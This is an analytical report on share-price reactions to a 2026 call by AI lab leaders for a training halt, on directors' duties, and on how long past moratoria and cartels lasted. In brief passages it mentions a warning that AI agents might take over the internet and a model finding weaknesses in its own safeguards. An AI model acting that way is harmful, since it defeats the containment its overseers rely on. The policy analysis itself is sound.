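The labs' leaders made their call on a Saturday, so investors in New York could not trade on it until Monday, 14 September. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, closed down 5.86%, and every company in it fell. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, lost only 0.5%. Choe (2026) reports in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that more of the S&P 500's shares rose than fell.

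The morning figures below are from Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. The closing figures are from 金融界, except the one for the chipmaker AMD, which is from 郑 (2026), in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*.

| | Morning of 14 September | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | almost −6% | −5.86% |
| Nvidia | more than −3% | −3.36% |
| AMD | −5% to −6% | −4.40% |
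| Amazon | about −1.6% | −1.26% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | +1.97% |
| Meta | about +1.4% | +2.71% |
| Alphabet | almost +2% | +3.06% |

The fall in Nvidia's share price cut its market value by $176.6 billion, two-fifths of the $441.5 billion it had gained on 27 August, when it forecast revenue growth of about 70%. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares, so investors could only trade companies connected to them. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo.

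Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained to Roytburg why chipmakers and their customers moved in opposite directions. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centers. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already own. Suppose a cloud company earns 100 from its operations and spends 80 on construction, leaving 20 in cash. If it halves its construction, it keeps 60, while its suppliers lose half their sales to it. Luria compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged as it cut back on new warehouses.

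Dan Ives, another technology analyst, argued that spending might not fall, because if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing, and the Chinese lab Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

Both explanations fit Meta's rise, but Luria's fits Alphabet's better. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose co-founder had endorsed the call, so it was one of the companies that others were supposed to catch up with, but its shares gained more than Meta's. Luria's explanation fits Amazon poorly, because Amazon spends as heavily as the others and its shares fell. Its stake in Anthropic might explain the fall, but Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and its shares rose.

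Software shares such as Adobe and Intuit gained more than 5%. This fits Ives's explanation, though Choe connects the gains with earlier losses, when investors feared that AI products would undercut these companies. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta rose between 12% and 14%, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). A halt would not obviously help them. Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, and investors who believed this had a reason to buy security shares whether or not anyone slowed down. Prices that Monday therefore reflected news about the danger as well as about a pause.

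### Other causes, and the recovery

Investors also feared rising oil prices and bond yields. Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel in the morning, after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time in nearly three years. High yields especially hurt AI companies, because much of their value lies in profits that are years away. Traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate increase that Wednesday at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

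These pressures had eased by the close. Oil finished 1% higher, and the ten-year yield ended at 4.98%, up from 4.96% on the Friday. Such small changes can't easily explain a 5.86% fall in chip shares on a day when Alphabet gained 3%, so the call probably caused much of the split.

The call for a halt probably didn't cause the whole fall in share prices. Teradyne, which makes equipment for testing chips, fell 13.3%. Even if a halt would make Teradyne worthless, the call could explain that fall by itself only if it raised the probability of a halt by about 13 percentage points. If a halt would halve Teradyne's value, the rise would have to be about 27 points. Investors were probably also reacting to something else, or had changed their minds about how much a halt would cost.

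Some of the selling also came before the call. 郑 reports that Nvidia lost 8.32% over the five trading days after 4 September, which would mean it had already dropped about 5% before Monday. Investors had worried for some time that AI shares were overpriced, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put the safety warnings in the news.

Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, called the debate a considerable new risk for chip shares but did not expect a fundamental slowdown, because leading labs had only recently started large infrastructure projects. He said chipmakers could meet investors' expectations only if construction went extremely well, which would make their shares sensitive to even a small chance of a halt. Luria doubted that any slowdown had begun, since no lab had announced a moratorium on training.

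Prices recovered within days. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, rose 0.7% over the week of the call. On 21 September it closed at a record 27,122.09 (The Brussels Times, *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street*, 2026), 3% above its level before Amodei's essay. A rough comparison of two reports in 每日经济新闻 shows that chip stocks recovered too. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down 6% at 11,114.65 during trading on 14 September (*费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点*, 2026). By the morning of 23 September it stood at 12,433.30 (*费城半导体指数日内跌2%*, 2026), about 5% above its level before the call.

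Investors may have decided that a halt was unlikely, but the recovery had other possible causes, as did the fall. Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*, attributes the chip rally of 21 September to optimism about a new AI agent from Meta. The Straits Times (2026), in *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat*, reports that oil fell to an 11-day low that day and bond yields also fell.

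Chip shares fell again in October. The index lost more than 11% in one week as investors worried about the cost of financing AI, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026). On 22 October it dropped 6.7%, more than on the day after the call. EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026) attributes the drop to doubts about whether the spending would pay off. Meanwhile, Meta had raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. Luria expected cloud companies to do the opposite in a real slowdown.

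### OpenAI's pauses, the bill and the second essay

If investors care about the source of a halt, they should react differently to a lab's own pause than to a bill that would require one. The events of 2026 are a poor test of this.

The chip index fell 4.98% on 18 August, the day OpenAI disclosed its first pause. 证券时报, in *凌晨，猛烈抛售，美股芯片全线大跌，发生了什么* (2026), attributes the sell-off to AI companies' borrowing, rising bond yields and stalled talks with Iran. An event study that ignored these factors could wrongly blame the pause. AI-related companies had issued $489 billion of debt so far that year, against an estimated $322 billion in all of 2025. AP's *Sinking AI stocks pull Wall Street further from its record* (2026) notes that the S&P 500 had also been slipping since the previous Thursday. Microsoft gained 0.23%, although as a part-owner of OpenAI it should have fallen if the pause had caused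 the sell-off.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, the day before the Nasdaq's record, but OpenAI had not yet disclosed it, so that record can't reflect investors' reaction to the pause. The Nasdaq set its next record on 5 October, according to dpa-AFX's *Tech-Heavy Nasdaq Jumps To New Record Closing High* (2026), before OpenAI had announced that training had resumed. Investors evidently did not regard one lab's pause as a threat to technology companies in general.

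The Sanders-Casar bill came out on 23 September. About forty minutes into trading that morning, the chip index was down 2.02%, an ordinary fall for this index. The bill was not a surprise, since Berkowitz had mentioned Sanders's campaign for a forced pause ten days earlier. It also had so little chance of passing that it should barely affect prices. If it raised the probability of a statutory halt from 1% to 2%, and the halt would cost chipmakers half their value, their shares would fall by about 0.5%. An event study could not detect a fall that small in shares that often move 2% in a day.

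Amodei's second essay is even harder to use as evidence, because it combined news that should push prices in different directions. Anthropic had delayed a training run and wanted strict legislation, but Amodei rejected a general pause.

These events therefore can't be used to separate the effect of a halt's source from the effect of its likelihood. A share price reflects the probability of a halt multiplied by the loss it would cause, and the source affects both. The September call also gave people reason to think that both an agreement and a law had become more likely. A researcher would need a separate estimate of the probability, perhaps from a betting market on whether Congress will pass a particular bill. If the market's estimate rose by 10 percentage points after a surprise vote and chip shares fell by 3%, the researcher could estimate that the law would lower the shares' value by 30%,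 provided nothing else moved either market that day.

### Why the source should matter to investors

A developer can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, but Congress would have to repeal or amend a statute with no end date. Suppose each month without large training runs costs a chipmaker 1% of its value. A voluntary pause that investors expect to last two months would then cost it only 2%, even if they are certain it will happen. A statute they expect to last 30 months would cost it 30%. On these assumptions, a 10-point rise in the probability of the statute would explain a 3% fall in the chipmaker's value, but fear of the voluntary pause alone would not.

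How soon a lab expects to restart also affects its chip orders. A lab that hopes to resume next month will keep its chips and its place in the queue for new ones, but one that expects to wait for years may cancel. Lenders have a separate concern because interest is still due during a pause. In August, the data center company QTS borrowed $3.9 billion at about 7.2% to finance a data center for Microsoft, so it owes roughly $280 million a year in interest.

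Shareholders in a single lab have good reason to prefer a law that also stops its rivals, because if their company pauses alone, its customers may leave and not come back. Someone who owns shares in every large developer cares less about this, because a customer who switches between developers is still buying from a company they own. That investor would lose little from a unilateral pause but a lot from an industrywide halt. Under a statute, Meta's shareholders would lose the advantage of owning a company that keeps developing while its rivals pause, though Meta could still save money on construction.

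A pause agreed among the labs could raise their profits. A lab with revenue of 10 that spends 4 on training its next model and 5 on everything else makes a profit of 1. If only this lab stopped training, it would save the 4 but might lose more than that in sales. If all its rivals stopped too, its customers would have no better model to switch to, so its profit could rise to 5, or higher if weaker competition let it raise prices. Investors would have to weigh this gain against the risk of antitrust lawsuits. A statute could raise profits in the same way without that risk.

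Anthropic and OpenAI kept competing for customers on price after the September call, despite what their chief executives had endorsed. By 23 September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which came close to its Fable 5.1 model at a 40% lower cost, and OpenAI had introduced two GPT-6 models at half price, according to 每日经济新闻.

### The two share offerings

Altman told Fortune in an interview published on the day of the call that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. According to Berkowitz, his reason was that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Xinhua gave the new date as 2027. The postponement is another competing explanation for the losses of 14 September, especially SoftBank's, since it delayed when OpenAI's early investors could sell. It may also have hurt chipmakers, because a public offering would have given OpenAI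 more money for computing power.

In September, Anthropic was reportedly still on course to list on the Nasdaq in the autumn, and it filed its registration document in October. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to avoid a costly pause. If a pause lowered the share price by 10%, Anthropic would have to sell 11% more shares to raise the same amount, which would leave its existing owners with a smaller part of the company.

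A listing could also make a pause easier to defend. A company's registration document must describe the main risks of buying its shares. If a lab warns there that it may stop training for safety reasons, investors can allow for this in the price they pay and will find it harder to complain later. After listing, the company must publish quarterly accounts and not mislead investors about its business. A lab that publicly promised to pause but secretly kept training would risk lawsuits from shareholders as well as retaliation from rivals.

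### Directors' duties when a pause is optional

Directors of an American company owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but these duties do not oblige them to take every profitable opportunity. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally accept a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal conflict of interest. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder sued because the Chicago Cubs baseball team refused to install lights for night games, which other teams found profitable. The club's president thought night games would harm the neighborhood. An Illinois court declined to intervene.

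A board could defend a unilateral pause in the same way, by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company or that customers would value its caution. Its defense would be weaker if it said the pause would benefit humanity at the shareholders' expense. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defense at the classified-ads company Craigslist, whose directors wanted to protect its culture of public service. The court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company could not pursue that aim at the expense of share value.

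Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom because both are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In 2025, Delaware's attorney general also secured a stricter rule requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide questions of safety and security. However, the public can't use a public benefit corporation's duties to force a pause, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

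Directors may also be held liable for ignoring danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders of an ice cream maker sue its directors after contaminated products killed three people, because the board had apparently made no effort to monitor food safety. A lab's board therefore needs some way to learn of serious warnings from its safety staff. But once it has considered them, the business judgment rule gives it wide discretion over whether to pause.

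If developers promise one another to pause, a board can still decide that the company is better off breaking the contract and paying the penalty. It can't treat a statute the same way, because Delaware courts consider it disloyal for directors to knowingly break the law for profit, even when the gain exceeds the expected fine. Shareholders could sue the directors personally, so a legislated pause can deter a board even when the fine alone would not.

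## How long pauses last: evidence from earlier halts

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses of 2026 lasted, or were planned to last, days or weeks, so evidence about longer halts has to come from other fields. That evidence shows that voluntary halts can outlast official ones. Amazon's voluntary ban on police use of its facial recognition software has lasted longer than either of the American government halts in this table.

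| Halt | Who called it | What stopped | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 (voluntary) | Eleven US scientists | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Until scientists had assessed the hazards | About 7 months | A conference agreed on safety rules |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012–13 (voluntary) | 39 researchers | Work that could make bird flu spread more easily among mammals | 60 days | About 12 months | The researchers declared it over |
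| IBM, from 2020 (voluntary) | IBM | Sales of general-purpose facial recognition | No end date | Over 5 years | No announced end by 2025 |
| Amazon, from 2020 (voluntary) | Amazon | Police use of its facial recognition software | One year | Over 5 years | Still in place in 2025 |
| Microsoft, from 2020 (voluntary) | Microsoft | Sales of facial recognition to US police | Until a national law | Over 5 years | Still in place in 2025 |
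| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 (unwritten, between states) | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | All nuclear tests | One year at first | About 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 (written, between states) | The same three states | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Unlimited | Over 60 years | Still in force |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 (official) | The White House | New federal money for some virus research | Until a new policy | 38 months | The government adopted the policy |
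| New York cryptocurrency mining, 2022–24 (statute) | The state legislature and governor | New permits for mining at fossil-fuel power plants | Two years | Two years | The law's end date |

### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. Berg's group could not punish anyone who refused, but laboratories generally complied. In February 1975 participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued official guidelines in June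 1976 and required the laboratories it funded to follow them.

Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates this moratorium from 1974 to 1976, which makes it nearly two years long instead of seven months. Its length depends on whether a halt ends when work resumes or when permanent rules replace temporary ones. Some laboratories had to stop again in July 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months. The council then extended the halt until it passed a local safety law the following February.

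Influenza researchers partly modeled their 2012 pause on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. Two laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread between ferrets, and critics feared that the methods could help somebody start a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the laboratories, admitted that he and his colleagues also worried that a government might stop the research.

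Researchers studying the transmission of H5N1 avian influenza planned to stop for 60 days but extended the pause while governments reviewed safety conditions. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had met the conditions and others nearly had. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that 40 researchers declared the pause over three months later. In their letter, they told scientists in the United States, and those elsewhere with American funding, to keep waiting until the US government had set its own conditions. The researchers could end their voluntary pause, but many still needed a government's permission and money to resume work.

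### Companies that stopped selling facial recognition

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their halts within four days in June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition business. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, to give Congress time to pass a law, and in 2021 extended the ban until further notice. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress had regulated it.

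These promises have probably lasted because they cost the companies little. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the best-known police users of Rekognition, had paid Amazon about $7 a month for its searches. Police could still buy facial recognition from other companies, such as Clearview AI and NEC, so the halts reduced police use of it much less than their length suggests.

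A promise can also be hard to apply when a valuable contract comes along. In 2023 IBM took a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric system for the British government that would match photographs for police and immigration officers. Critics accused IBM of breaking its promise. IBM replied that it had kept the promise because the system could not process video and was not for mass surveillance. Without an outside judge, IBM could decide for itself what the promise covered.

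### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic made a broader promise that lasted 29 months. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the Centre for the Governance of AI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

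Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company from the start to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that would soon cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 revision relaxed this condition, so that Anthropic could consider lowering its requirements if any rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The revision also lengthened the interval between some full assessments from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety margin in the tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

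Anthropic removed its unilateral promise in February 2026. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

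Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word by revising the policy. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, so it could make the change without breaking its own procedures. But if a developer can withdraw a promise because its rivals have not made the same one, those rivals have little reason to rely on the promise.

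The July version contains two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines mainly by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research is likely to double the pace of progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
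- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when several developers are closely matched and one of them is careless or secretive. That is when competition is most likely to make safety worse, and when stopping alone would hurt Anthropic the most. Under the policy, Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to.

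On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Both promises also depend on Anthropic's competitors, so meeting the threshold did not by itself require a delay.

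Anthropic announced its training delay less than three weeks later. Amodei called the decision proactive and said the company could extend the delay if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The delay therefore has a condition for ending, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has been met.

### Nuclear tests before and after a treaty

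In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year once talks on a permanent ban began that October, and Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

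The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and tested a bomb two days later. It then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, so it must have been preparing while it kept to the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. An AI developer could similarly keep to a training pause while preparing data, chips and experiments to use when the pause ended.

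In 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but none has done so. Putting the ban in a written treaty made withdrawal more formal and politically harder. The treaty was also easier to keep than the moratorium because it allowed underground tests.

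The negotiators left out underground tests partly because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes, whereas other countries could detect atmospheric tests from far away. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop the development of nuclear weapons.

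### Halts that governments ordered

After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. It also asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy for reviewing this research, which took 38 months. The NIH exempted about half of the 21 projects first affected, and scientists with private or foreign money could continue.

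The government imposed this halt without legislation or fines, by using its control over grants. It has much less of this power over AI companies, which pay for their research mostly with private money. The 2017 policy did not prevent another pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which President Trump ordered in May 2025 while officials wrote a new policy.

New York's cryptocurrency law imposed a real but narrow halt. From November 2022, the state could not issue new permits to fossil-fuel power plants that generated electricity for the most energy-intensive kind of mining. Companies that already had permits could keep mining, as could those that drew power from the public grid. The law also ordered a study of mining's environmental effects, but the end of the moratorium did not depend on the results, and it expired after exactly two years.

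### How statutes give way

New York's law expired on a date set by its sunset clause. Legislators can also repeal a halt before the conditions for lifting it are met. From the early 1980s, Wisconsin barred new nuclear power plants until there was a permanent site for their waste and the plants would benefit electricity customers. The state repealed the restriction in 2016, when the United States still had no such site.

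Courts can end an official halt early. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month stop to deepwater drilling. Drilling companies sued, and a federal judge blocked the order within a month. The department issued a revised order in July and lifted it in October, several weeks early. A clear statute would have been harder to challenge than an agency's order.

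Legislators can also postpone a law's requirements before they begin, as the European Union did with its AI Act. Developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, were due to meet the Act's main requirements from 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act since its adoption in 2024. The requirements for stand-alone systems now begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

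The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, officially because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains. Those requirements are not a pause, and the EU did not abolish them, but a pause law that began only once an agency had written its tests could be delayed in the same way. If a pause starts at once, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, missed deadlines would instead lengthen it. Missed deadlines are why the gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years.

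### How long cartels last

Economists have collected much more evidence on cartels, whose members face the same temptation to defect as developers in an agreed pause. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Together they existed for 654 years, so on average about one in eight of those still operating broke up each year.

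Cartels in other samples broke up sooner. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of earlier research, puts their average duration at about five years. But many collapsed within a year and many others lasted between five and ten, so the average describes few of them well.

Nearly 80% of the 81 cartels ended when antitrust authorities intervened, but some members went to the authorities because their cartel was no longer profitable. The French company Rhône-Poulenc reported a cartel in the feed additive methionine, which could no longer control prices after the rival producer Monsanto refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its successful cartel in another chemical, methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

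Competition from outsiders ended some cartels without action by the authorities. A vitamin B6 cartel broke up after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. Across the earlier studies, Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors and disputes over terms ended cartels more often than cheating did. The threat from new competitors also grew over time, because they had longer to respond to the cartel's high prices. A long AI pause would likewise give developers outside it more time to respond.

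Cartels that compensated members whose sales fell short of their agreed share were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may not be the cause, since members may retaliate mostly when an agreement is already failing. Still, this is a reason not to rely only on the threat to resume racing. AI developers could instead agree in advance to compensate a company that has to stop work on a valuable model because it failed a test.

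The eight-year average for cartels in the 2010 sample is probably far too long as a forecast for an AI pause. Price-fixing is meant to raise its members' profits, while a pause requires developers to give up better products and possibly their lead. Prosecutors also tend to miss cartels that fail within months, so the sample overstates how long cartels last on average. However, developers with an antitrust exemption would not have to hide their pause from the law as cartels do, which could help it last longer.

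### What makes a halt last

A halt tends to last longer if it continues by default than if it must be renewed. Suppose five AI developers review a pause every three months and any one of them can end it. If each has an independent 95% chance of agreeing to continue, the pause survives a given review 77% of the time and lasts about 13 months on average. A statute with no end date would last ten years on average if legislators had a 10% chance of repealing it each year. If it instead expired each year unless renewed, and legislators renewed it half the time, it would last two years on average.

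A halt that needs regular renewal can still last for decades. From 1982 to 2008, Congress blocked oil leasing off much of the American coast through provisions in its annual spending laws. It had to pass those laws anyway to fund the government, so opponents of the ban had to fight to remove it. Congress let the ban lapse in 2008, when gasoline prices were high. Legislators could attach an AI pause to a spending law in the same way.

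The condition for lifting a halt matters just as much. Berg's colleagues could meet theirs by holding a conference and agreeing on safer methods, but nobody in Wisconsin could build the national nuclear waste site that the state's condition required. If developers can end a halt by improving their safeguards, they have a reason to improve them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei prefers limits on training to limits on computing power partly for this reason. But if the people who want to resume also judge whether they have met the condition, they may end the halt too early.

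Parties keep to a pause longer when they lose little by staying in it or would lose a lot by leaving. Amazon gave up little revenue from the police, and resuming sales could have brought bad publicity. A researcher who ignored government funding rules could lose a grant. Anthropic dropped its promise when it expected that stopping alone could make it lose its place at the frontier. Investors did not react badly when it later announced a six-week training delay. Its newly listed shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, Nolan reports, though the delay was short and the announcement also contained other news.

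The number of parties has a less consistent effect. The H5N1 pause had 39 original signatories and outlasted its deadline, while the nuclear moratorium among three countries lasted less than three years. The influenza researchers worked in a small field and depended on many of the same funders and journals, so breaking the pause could have ended a researcher's career. Even a large group can maintain a pause if its members all depend on an institution that can punish them for breaking it.

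Good verification helps parties tell a breach from a false alarm. The Partial Test Ban Treaty has lasted partly because atmospheric tests are hard to hide. But verification alone could not have saved the 1958 moratorium, because the Soviet Union announced that it was leaving. It could have helped only if inspectors had noticed Soviet preparations to resume testing early enough for other countries to respond.

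### How far the comparison reaches

Nine halts are too few to measure the separate effects of these conditions, and they are not independent. The influenza researchers borrowed from the recombinant DNA moratorium, the test ban grew out of the same negotiations as the nuclear moratorium, and the three technology companies acted in the same week. The table also leaves out calls for a halt that nobody followed. Counting the 2023 open letter on AI as a halt of zero months would make voluntary pauses look less durable.

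The halts also stopped different activities, which makes the effect of their source hard to isolate. New York's law lasted longer than the recombinant DNA moratorium, but cryptocurrency mining and gene splicing have different risks, costs and supporters. A fair test would compare a voluntary halt and a statutory one on the same activity in similar places. The two influenza halts come closest, though the second covered more viruses and was imposed through government funding, which many of the researchers needed.

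Frontier AI developers have much more money at stake than the biologists did, and a better model can help them build the next one. They would also find it harder to agree on when to resume. Microbiologists in 1975 already knew how to contain dangerous organisms and could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. AI researchers have no equally dependable way to contain a model that can find weaknesses in its own safeguards.

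Lost time also matters more in AI than it did in H5N1 research. The H5N1 pause lasted about six times as long as planned, and most of the researchers who took part could return to much the same work. If the leading American labs planned a 60-day pause and it overran by the same factor, it would last about a year, and a rival three months behind could catch up in the first three months.
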